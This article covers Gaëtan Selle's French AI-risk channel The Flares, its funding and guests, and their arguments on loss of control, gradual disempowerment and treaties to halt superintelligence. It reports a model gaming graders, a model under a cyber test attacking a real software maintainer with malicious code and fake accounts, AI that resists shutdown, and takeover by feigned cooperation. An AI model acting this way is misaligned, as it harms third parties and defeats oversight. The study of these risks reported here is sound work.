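# Gaëtan Selle's interviews on AI risk for The Flares

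## What The Flares is and whom Selle interviews about AI

The Flares is a French non-profit that makes videos and podcasts about the future of humanity. Gaëtan Selle, a French-Australian filmmaker, co-founded it and runs its YouTube channel, where he interviews researchers, campaigners and essayists about advanced AI and its risks. Most guests work in English, and The Flares began inviting them partly because there was so little material in French on the subjects they discuss.

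Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, so a permanent worldwide tyranny could count even if everyone survived. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

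Selle started from longtermism and came to concentrate on AI. Longtermists have a particular reason to worry about existential risks, since such a catastrophe would prevent every later generation from existing. But people who care only about those alive today also have enough reason to fear superintelligence, if the danger is real and near.

### From science fiction to AI safety

Selle comes from Franche-Comté, in eastern France. He saw *The Matrix* at ten and started shooting amateur films with friends, according to IMDb's *Gaetan Selle*. He moved to London in 2014, then to New Zealand and Australia. He founded a small film studio, Enora Studio, with Marc M. Durand. The Flares developed alongside it as a group of storytellers who wrote articles and short stories and made science fiction for the web. Selle posts as Gaetan_Selle on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to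 use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. He says there that he has more than ten festival awards and 80 nominations.

That movement provided the first substantial funding. In July 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for outreach. Its staff members abergal and ClaireZabel (2021) wrote in *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* that they hoped to make longtermism and related ideas "routine parts of conversation in intellectual spaces". In December 2021 Selle obtained a $50,000 contract for French videos about longtermism. The aim, according to Open Philanthropy's *Gaetan Selle videos about longtermism*, was to enlarge the community of people who want to improve the long-term future. Selle spent about a year writing and producing three animated films with an illustrator, a composer and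 a voice actor, and all three were online by February 2023.

By then, Selle was inviting English-speaking experts and captioning the whole conversation in French. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Otto Barten had already been on the show. Captions only help people who watch, so this format suits YouTube better than an audio feed.

In spring 2025, AI was still one subject among many on The Flares. The Flares runs two interview series, a general one identified only by episode numbers and another called "Humain, Demain" ("Human, Tomorrow"). It released five episodes across the two between 12 April and 17 May 2025. Episode 61 of the general series was an interview with Tom Bry-Chevalier on cultured meat and alternative proteins. The guests on "Humain, Demain" were Laurent Alexandre on the futures of artificial and human intelligence, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston on preserving the brain to suspend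 death, Sandberg on the far future, and Syd Lonreiro on cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Judging by these episodes, the show was as much about transhumanism as about AI. Selle's own writing also went beyond AI. In May 2022 he argued on the forum for abolishing the biology of suffering as a longtermist project.

But he had been thinking about dangerous AI for some time. In 2023 he shot *Escape Experiment*, a short film that cost about $3,000, in which an AI tries to escape onto the web one night and has to get past its programmer and a janitor. The idea comes from an experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In this "AI-box" experiment, one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to let it out, using only conversation. Selle conceded that some people might find the scenario dated, but thought it still illustrated how an AI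 could exploit human weakness.

In 2026, both the share of Selle's time that went to AI and the purpose of his work changed. In an older profile on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, he described himself as an "EA aligned" producer who wanted to raise awareness of longtermism, existential risks and "existential hopes". His current profile introduces him as a filmmaker raising awareness of the risks of AI. It includes longtermism in a list of topics but no longer mentions existential hopes. He is also developing his first feature film, about a superintelligent AI.

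### Audience and money

The most detailed account of the channel is a request for $60,000 that Selle posted on Manifund in early 2026. In it he described a "recent editorial pivot towards AI safety". The Flares then had nearly 80,000 subscribers and had drawn about 8 million views over roughly eight years. Several of its videos had passed 100,000 views, including a recent explanation of the METR graph, which had about 104,000 and was still gaining more. METR is an American group that tests AI systems, and its graph tracks the length of the tasks that the best systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans.

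Production was slow in 2025, when Selle worked on the channel part-time and made one video essay and around ten podcast episodes. Five of those episodes came out in the five weeks of April and May described above. In the first months of 2026 he made five video essays and five podcast episodes, and the channel gained nearly 2,000 subscribers.

The Future of Life Institute and the Frame Fellowship paid for the difference. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave $6,000 in January 2026, enough for about one day a week over six months. The fellowship gave him two months of full-time work. As advertised in *The Frame Fellowship*, it offered storytellers eight weeks in San Francisco with flights, housing, a stipend and mentors, including Rob Miles, who makes well-known videos on AI safety. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026), its co-founder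 reported more than 150 applications for the first cohort, which ran from January to March with 11 fellows. They produced over 260 pieces of content, and the article includes the METR video among a handful of examples.

Selle took the faster output as a sign of what he could produce in a year of full-time work. That is plausible but may be optimistic, because he had a studio, mentors and paid living costs during those two months and would spend the year working alone at home. He promised at least two video essays a month, plus podcast episodes, after making only one essay in all of 2025. Most of the $60,000 would have gone on his own pay. Crowdfunding and YouTube had brought in roughly $500 over the previous twelve months, and he expected to return to the slower part-time schedule if the request failed.

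Whether it succeeded is unconfirmed. Manifund returns donors' pledges when a project misses its minimum. Selle's current Manifund profile mentions the fellowship and backing from Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, but no $60,000 grant.

Selle argued for the money partly on the grounds that very few established creators make serious and accessible work on advanced AI risk in French. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, reported in its own Manifund funding request, *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, that it had advised YouTubers on the subject and that one of the resulting videos had passed 4 million views, half as many as The Flares had gathered in its whole existence. The video was almost certainly someone else's, since Selle would hardly have left such a number out of his own request. A large general channel can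 evidently reach more people with one video on AI than a specialist reaches in years, but The Flares can return to the subject every few weeks and give a guest an hour or more.

### The guests

Seven people have confirmed appearances as guests on AI or its risks.

| Guest | Background | Episode | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anders Sandberg | Swedish futurist, for many years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | "Avenir Lointain, Superintelligence et Économie Post-Rareté", 26 April 2025, 68 minutes; also a guest before March 2023 | English |
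| Stuart Armstrong | AI safety researcher, formerly at the same institute | Before March 2023 | English |
| Otto Barten | Director of the Existential Risk Observatory, in the Netherlands | Before March 2023 | English |
| Laurent Alexandre | French surgeon, essayist and entrepreneur | "Les Futurs de l'Intelligence Artificielle et Humaine", 12 April 2025, 100 minutes | French |
| Malo Bourgon | Chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | By early 2026 | Unconfirmed |
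| David Krueger | Machine-learning researcher, of the non-profit Evitable | By early 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Max Winga | ControlAI | By early 2026 | Unconfirmed |

Of the seven, only Alexandre certainly spoke French. Sandberg, whose 2025 episode is the best documented of the other six, spoke English, as did Armstrong and Barten. Bourgon, Krueger and Winga do their public work mainly in English. In the funding request, Selle named these three as prominent figures he had interviewed, without dates or titles, and added "and others", so the true list is longer.

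MIRI, which Bourgon runs, is a Californian institute that worked on alignment long before most of the field existed. Bourgon has explained his views at length elsewhere, for instance to Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). Winga works for ControlAI, a non-profit whose founder, Andrea Miotti, wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence (*The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, 2026).

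The table includes none of the French organisations that work on AI risk. No confirmed episode of The Flares features anyone from CeSIA, EffiSciences (an association that draws students and researchers to such problems) or Pause IA (which campaigns in France for a temporary halt to training more capable AI systems). There is also no confirmed episode with Lê Nguyên Hoang, the mathematician behind the French channel Science4All. Selle's back catalogue is long, so an episode with one of these groups or with Hoang may well exist. Hoang did give an interview to Le Futurologue, another French podcast with a similar theme that is easy to confuse with The Flares.

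Judging by the confirmed list of guests, The Flares has mostly brought an English-language discussion to French viewers, as it set out to do. The drawback is that Selle wants his viewers to write to French politicians, and a researcher in Oxford or a campaigner used to addressing American lawmakers may not have much to say about what the French parliament could do.

### What Selle wants viewers to do

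Selle openly wants his viewers to act on what they learn. One of his main calls to action directs those who worry about AI to the website of Pause IA, which has tools for contacting their elected representatives in France. He hopes to "help convert concern into concrete democratic action" and to shift the Overton window, the range of policies that the public treats as respectable. He also sees a strategic reason to work in French. Europe has a large part in regulating AI, he argues, so what French speakers understand about it could affect how governments handle the technology well beyond France. He reports views and subscribers but not how many people went on to write to a deputy, so there is less evidence that he prompts political action, the effect he cares about most, than that he reaches an audience.

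Selle does the research, chooses and contacts the guests, asks the questions and edits the interviews, while the other co-founder looks after the newsletter and the website. The three guests he put forward to donors all work for organisations that want governments to restrain or stop the race to superintelligence. His recent funders share that concern, and he would have needed more funders who share it to earn a full-time salary. None of this suggests that a funder picked a guest or a question. The $6,000 was a small sum, and he had already made a film about an AI escaping its box. The funding is more likely to affect whom he invites. A viewer who watched only the interviews with Bourgon, Krueger and Winga would hear people disagree about how to stop superintelligence, but might never hear from a researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

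The video essays take a stronger position than the interviews, since Selle argues in his own voice. One follows a single superintelligence called Omni, which spreads everywhere and sabotages its rivals. JulienG (2026), a French programmer who had never heard of the channel until YouTube recommended the video, praised its writing and images in *L'IA et le mythe du combat ultime*. But he objected that the story depended on unstated assumptions, above all that there would be only one such AI. In an interview, Selle can put an objection like that to a guest and get an answer, which is a good reason to value the interviews above the essays.

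Selle has also interviewed Laurent Alexandre, whose message is very different. His 100-minute episode was the longest of the five released in spring 2025. *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence* records that at a dinner debate in January, three months before the episode came out, he predicted that human intelligence would amount to a thousandth of AI's within a decade and urged businesses to rethink their strategies. Pause IA's supporters could accept much of that forecast but draw the opposite conclusion. The invitation suggests that Selle doesn't only talk to allies. However, it dates from the year before the pivot, when The Flares still covered AI alongside cryonics and cultured meat, and none of the guests he has named since is known for urging people to adapt to superintelligence instead of preventing it.

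## Why guests think humans could lose control of AI

Malo Bourgon and David Krueger both think that humans could lose control of AI and die out as a result, but they stress different ways this could happen. There seems to be no public transcript of Selle's interviews with them. But Bourgon made his case to Spencer Greenberg, and Krueger has made his in a 2025 paper and several other interviews.

Humans lose control of AI when they can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that shape events. In a sudden takeover, an AI system or a group of them seizes power against people's wishes, perhaps after pretending to cooperate. In gradual disempowerment, people lose control step by step as institutions come to rely on AI and need people less, and no AI has to rebel or deceive anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, calls people disempowered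 once they cannot "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a similar name for a different process. It defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. Krueger's version needs no such event, so a society that acts only after a disaster might act too late.

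### Bourgon's argument, premise by premise

Bourgon told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that most of the leading AI companies have said publicly that they are trying to build superintelligence, and that chatbots are only a step towards it. He said such a system would probably outdo all humans combined and be as far ahead of us as we are of a mouse.

A common objection is that AI companies' claims, including their warnings of danger, are marketing. Greenberg and Bourgon both doubt it. Warning of human extinction alarms regulators, which makes it an unlikely way to attract investment, and several of the chief executives were writing about the danger before they ran these companies. This is a good reason to think they are sincere, but sincere people can still fail, and a very intelligent system might have less power than Bourgon supposes. Greenberg pointed out that the cleverest people don't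 run the world. Bourgon replied that persuasion and strategy are also skills, and that developers can train an AI in them even if they rarely go together with mathematical talent in humans.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton professor, argued instead in a debate on the Limitless Podcast that AI is powerful but controllable and will reshape society slowly. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice mistakes. But according to Bourgon, AI companies plan to have AI automate AI research. They can do that inside their own data centres while other businesses are still deciding what to buy.

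His next premise is that whatever aims a model ends up with come out of its training rather than being written in by developers. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers over and over until its answers score well. Nobody can open the finished model and read a list of its goals. Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025), an interview with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, uses the phrase "grown not crafted" for this way of making models.

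Greenberg described work that located the parts of a model that track emotions such as anger, and changed the model's behaviour by intervening on them. Bourgon accepted that such correlations exist but said that nobody yet understands what the structures are or how they work. He seems right that much is still unknown, since finding where a model represents anger falls far short of identifying its goals.

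Another objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system would also be good. Bourgon answers with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with any goal. He says this means we can't rely on intelligence alone to make a system kind, but it doesn't show that training will produce bad goals.

Bourgon's third premise is that good behavior in every test doesn't prove a model is aligned, because developers mostly correct the faults they can see and can't check whether they have removed the cause. A long record of good conduct in varied situations should still count for something, as it does when we judge people. But Bourgon only needs the weaker claim that such a record isn't enough to justify risking everyone's lives on a system far more capable than any that people have tested.

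The bet matters so much because of his last premise, that a mistake with such a system may be irreversible. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot, but a system with better technology and strategy than all its opponents could prevent its own withdrawal. Bourgon compares those opponents to people with spears who had never seen a gun. The natural reply is that AI improves in steps, so weaker systems will fail first and developers will learn from them. Much of the dispute is about whether those lessons would apply to stronger systems. A system too weak to win a conflict has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, so developers may learn little from its good behaviour about a successor that could win.

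Bourgon said he would put the chance of disaster at 75% or more on some days and at 25% on others. He wouldn't board a plane with either chance of crashing, and he considers anything near 10% unacceptable when all of civilisation is at stake, so showing that his estimates are too high wouldn't be enough to refute him. He wants an international agreement to stop the AI race.

### From thought experiments to tests

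Selle made a film about an AI in a box, a subject that Stuart Armstrong, one of his early guests, has also studied. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged that an "oracle", an AI that can only answer questions, is safer than an AI free to act but still dangerous. Armstrong and three MIRI researchers then wrote *Corrigibility* (2015), about how to design an AI that lets people switch it off. An AI with a goal has a reason to resist, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. One remedy is to adjust its rewards so that it expects to do equally well whether or not it is switched off, but then it has no reason to keep the off switch working.

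Armstrong and his colleagues reasoned about hypothetical agents whose goals a designer would write as a formula. Developers have since built very capable systems without writing such a formula, which makes the systems' goals harder to know. But researchers now have real models to experiment on.

An experiment published in July 2026 bears directly on whether good behaviour proves alignment. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do the task well or to please the grader, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues told these two possibilities apart. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, and OpenAI, the company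 behind ChatGPT, collaborated on the work.

The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, written like news articles or textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code while the developer prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did coding tasks, and the researchers calculated a "grader gap":

grader gap = share of answers in that style when the grader likes it − share when the grader dislikes it

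The gap is positive when the model follows the grader's preference and negative when it follows the developer's. Making the two preferences conflict rules out the innocent explanation that the model writes in the grader's style because it assumes everyone wants it. The researchers also checked the method on a model that another group had trained to cheat. On one coding feature, that model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

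They applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. The same thing happened in tests of honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to complete the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, while the early version was much less sensitive to this. A model can evidently pass an honesty test because it thinks the grader rewards honesty, which is what Bourgon fears. But wanting a high score is different from wanting power, and the result doesn't show how o3 behaves after safety training.

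There is also evidence of models taking harmful actions. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted.

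*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked at least as often as before, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. It was still pursuing the task its testers had set, so it seems more ruthless than rebellious. Even so, judging the model by its stated opinions would have made people too optimistic about its behaviour.

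Anthropic's assessment of the danger from current models has become slightly less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe as very low. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated it low, though the company said the evidence could still have supported the older rating. Part of its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour would probably have come to light.

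Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

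Bourgon could accept their reason for reassurance without changing his mind, since he himself says that today's chatbots pose no existential danger. That reason also weakens as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

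### Krueger and gradual disempowerment

Krueger helped set up the British institute that tested Mythos 5. He left in early 2024, partly because he thought safety testing was immature and gave false assurance. He takes sudden takeover seriously. In *Two Visions of AI Apocalypse* (Wright, 2025), recorded that September, he and the writer Robert Wright discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of an AI takeover and then Krueger's alternative, gradual disempowerment. This danger could remain even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

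Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them by voting and by choosing what to buy. The more important reason, they think, is that these institutions can't function without people. American workers have received about 60% of national output in pay for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Even a dictator needs human soldiers, who may refuse to shoot. If AI can do all the work, that dependence ends, and nobody has ever seen how institutions behave without it.

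A hypothetical insurance company with 2,000 employees first uses AI to answer letters, which saves money and pleases customers. Then AI settles claims while staff check a sample, until a rival drops the checks and cuts its prices, and the insurer does the same. It also stops hiring trainees, since there seems little point in spending years teaching people work that AI will soon do. Before long, nobody on the staff could take the work back. Finally, AI sets prices and chooses investments, and the directors approve decisions they can't evaluate. If they insisted on using their own judgement, shareholders could sue them for running the business badly, Krueger suggests in Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview in the magazine Merion West.

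The government of the same country now collects less income tax, so it taxes the profits of automated firms and pays everyone a basic income. Both policies are reasonable, even generous. The government automates the tax and benefits offices because AI makes fewer errors, then uses AI to draft regulations that have become too complicated for officials. It also automates its army and intelligence services because rival states are automating theirs. By the end, the insurer needs no workers and sells much of its cover to other automated firms. Nobody chose this outcome, but the government can now pay its bills and keep order without ordinary citizens' taxes or labour.

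Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. They present a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so the early signs might be encouraging.

### Could voters, owners or the law reverse it?

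People could still vote, but a government that didn't need them would have less to fear from ignoring them. A strike would stop nothing, and an automated police force would not side with a crowd. The paper compares this to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, a rich oil producer that has remained a democracy, but it was already a stable one when it found the oil. Basic income would keep people fed but give the state power over them. David Duvenaud, one of Krueger's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that many citizens might become something like full-time activists, because lobbying for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead.

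Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out how people notice what is happening to them and organise against it. He points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the screenwriters who went on strike for protection against AI. The workers under threat are now often skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers could. Europe, China and the United States may also go in different directions. Mattila raised a similar objection with Krueger, that poor villages and North Korea have held out against plenty of technology. Krueger answered that whoever refuses AI becomes weaker than those who adopt it.

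Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, so they are less likely to slide smoothly into irrelevance than the paper implies. But he concedes that the Luddites' impact was often short-lived. Resistance works best while employers and governments still need the people resisting. If wages rise before they collapse, the fewest people would see a reason to protest during the period when protest would be most effective.

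Owners could keep their shares after workers had lost their jobs, but Krueger argues that the most successful owners will be those who hand their decisions to AI. They would still have the money, but the AI would choose how to spend it. Duvenaud gave Rob Wiblin the historical parallel of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

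This part of the argument is less convincing than the part about workers. A person who hires a good fund manager can still dismiss him, and an owner whose AI was truly aligned could tell it to stop, though returns would fall. Krueger says the outcome at this point depends entirely on alignment. If alignment succeeded, the more likely result would be a small group of very powerful owners. He considers that a serious danger too, though probably a temporary one.

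Wright's conversation with Krueger turned to whether people can and should stay in the loop, and Mattila asked Krueger whether governments could require it, for instance by forbidding AI to control money. Krueger thinks enforcement would take unprecedented surveillance, because people can run AI software on their own computers and free versions of new systems tend to appear within about a year. His conclusion seems hasty. A state can regulate banks, courts and large employers without watching every laptop, and European data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects on people. The harder problem is ensuring that people actually control the decisions, since an official could comply with the rule by approving a thousand AI recommendations a day without being able to understand any of them unless another AI helped.

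## Whether the development of superintelligence should be stopped

Several of Selle's guests conclude that the safest time to stop superintelligence is before anyone builds it, because people might be unable to correct it once it exists. They differ over what governments should forbid and when they should allow it again. There seems to be no public record of Selle pressing any of them on whether a halt is feasible.

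### Regulation, pause and prohibition

Ordinary regulation lets companies keep building stronger systems if they meet requirements such as testing, and it usually has no end date. A pause temporarily halts the training of more capable systems, while a prohibition bans superintelligence until stated conditions are met.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training advanced AI systems. In late 2025 the institute asked instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The law firm DDG stresses that lifting the ban would require both strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be safe and controllable. A six-month pause ends on time even if nobody has learned anything, but a prohibition could last indefinitely, since scientists might never agree about a kind of system that nobody is allowed to build.

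A ban must also define what it bans. Noyon (2026), in *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, reports that French sceptics find terms like "artificial general intelligence" too vague, and think talk of apocalypse distracts from the financial bubble, the deskilling of work and the carbon footprint of data centres. Most proposals avoid this vagueness by limiting something that inspectors can measure before a model exists. A compute threshold, for example, is a legal limit based on the number of operations a developer uses to train a model.

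### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

Malo Bourgon's institute, MIRI, has drafted a treaty on this basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released for free in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the limit would rule out training new models with that much computation. People could keep using existing models.

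To enforce this, governments would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect serious AI companies but not gamers or most university laboratories.

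Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over many years, experts agreed on the methods, and governments had strong controls on misuse. That could take decades. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but don't want to rely on it. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that systems that can may already be dangerous.

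Bourgon doesn't expect governments to sign all this at once. He told Clearer Thinking that Washington and Beijing could start by stopping their companies from openly releasing models with dangerous abilities, such as expert hacking. Each side could check compliance easily, because anyone can see whether a model is available to download. The two governments could then disclose more about their systems, give notice of large training runs and count their chips. The plan's weakness is that it is slow, and Bourgon himself doubts that there are ten or twenty years to build trust.

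### Persuading lawmakers and the public

A treaty needs political support. ControlAI, where Max Winga works, focuses on explaining the danger to lawmakers and asking them to say publicly that they take it seriously. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Bourgon has also found policymakers in Washington receptive. He says many of them tell him the AI companies' plans sound crazy when he explains them. But politicians risk little by backing a statement, and binding rules on powerful systems are a much smaller step than the worldwide ban that ControlAI's founder wants.

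Otto Barten's Existential Risk Observatory tries first to inform the public, on the theory that governments will act once enough voters know about the danger. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Barten, Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin also propose a treaty that would set a compute threshold above which developers would face audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would run the system and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

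Barten's treaty lets companies continue until an auditor stops them, whereas MIRI's draft requires them to stop now and wait for the coalition's permission to resume. Barten's version involves giving up less and should be easier to sign. But it depends on auditors recognising a dangerous system in time, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report suggest they might not.

### What Pause IA asks for

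Selle sends worried viewers to Pause IA, the French branch of the international movement PauseAI. Maxime Fournes, a former AI researcher, became the movement's president in December 2025 and set out its position in an interview in *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle* (2026), an issue of the Belgian economic review Gresea Échos. He wants companies to stop pursuing general systems that match or exceed humans and to build specialised ones instead, for medicine or education for example. He doesn't want to switch off existing systems.

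He gives two conditions for resuming development. Developers must be able to show, in a way others can check, that an AI pursues exactly the goal they gave it. Society must also have decided who controls such systems and how to share the wealth when nobody needs human labour. Despite the movement's name, this is closer to a prohibition than a pause, because it has no end date and the second condition is a political question that may never be settled.

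Fournes's demands for legislation are more modest. He wants developers to obtain permission before any training run above a certain compute threshold, though he names no figure. He also wants independent safety tests before release, risk management like that already used in aviation and nuclear power, and an emergency procedure for withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous. A French deputy or a member of the European Parliament could vote for these measures.

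He supports the European Union's AI Act as a first step but complains that it classifies risks by use, sets no ceiling on computing power and requires no permission for training. He is right about the last two, but the first complaint is too sweeping because the Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models and presumes a systemic risk once training exceeds 10^25 operations. Pause IA could ask French politicians to require a licence for training above that threshold.

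A French law can't stop AI training in California. Pause IA called a march in Paris for 14 November 2026, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand an international treaty, according to Boero's (2026) *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*. The announcement in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA*, addressed the demand to Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet in China, rather than to the French government. Europe does have one strong source of leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

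CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* reports an OpinionWay survey in which 8% of French respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it strongly or pause it temporarily. Pause IA's *La faisabilité d'une pause* puts public support for a pause at nearly 70%. The survey's 42% is well below that, even though it includes people who would only slow AI down.

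### Why a compute threshold wears out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If training a certain model takes 10^26 operations today, an equally capable one will take 10^26 ÷ 6^t operations after t years. It reaches 10^24, a hundredth of the original, when 6^t = 100:

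t = log 100 ÷ log 6 ≈ 2.6 years

Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold progress a year, which gives 4.2 years.

| Years from now | Operations needed at sixfold progress | Operations needed at threefold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
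| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^23 |

A high threshold can be out of date from the start. California's law on frontier models defines them using a threshold of 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that.

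MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, but it has also become less effective. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train in 2025. If training became six times more efficient in a year, an equally good model would then need about 8 × 10^23, so a company could legally train it under a limit that would have forbidden the original.

The allowance of 16 unmonitored chips becomes riskier in the same way. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, the 16 together would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Today, two years of secret training would produce a model weaker than many that people can download for free. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the same two-year run, started 2.6 years from now, would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

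To address this problem, Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms for general AI. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview these people and encourage whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that the medium-sized runs used only approved methods. The restrictions would have to hold almost perfectly, because progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

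The threshold would keep its meaning if nobody found better algorithms, so the restrictions answer the problem in principle. But an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre. Counting human experts also matters less when AI can do some of their work, and the draft lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that once AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would need more invasive controls, on the use of models as well as on training. METR's November review suggests that this point may be approaching. The restrictions would probably slow the threshold's erosion without ending it, and the coalition would have to keep lowering its limits, as the draft allows.

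Fournes says that Pause IA wants research redirected towards specialised systems, not halted. Unless someone enforces that redirection, a threshold in his version would become ineffective about as fast as the table shows.

### Would rivals comply, and could anyone check?

A government that stops while its rival carries on could lose the race and gain no safety. Pause IA plays this down, suggesting that a pause in the United States, or even in California alone, could be enough for now because China is considerably behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Fournes thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to impose a worldwide halt, but Scher and colleagues expect a third country to catch up within a couple of years unless the coalition enforces the rules everywhere.

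Bourgon answers that "nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control". If both governments believed this, each would have a reason to stop and to want the other to stop. But a government that expects to solve alignment will still want to win the race, so his argument depends on first persuading leaders of the danger. He is encouraged by the example of *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that depressed Ronald Reagan and, in Bourgon's view, helped persuade him to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. He also thinks Trump likes deals enough to change his mind.

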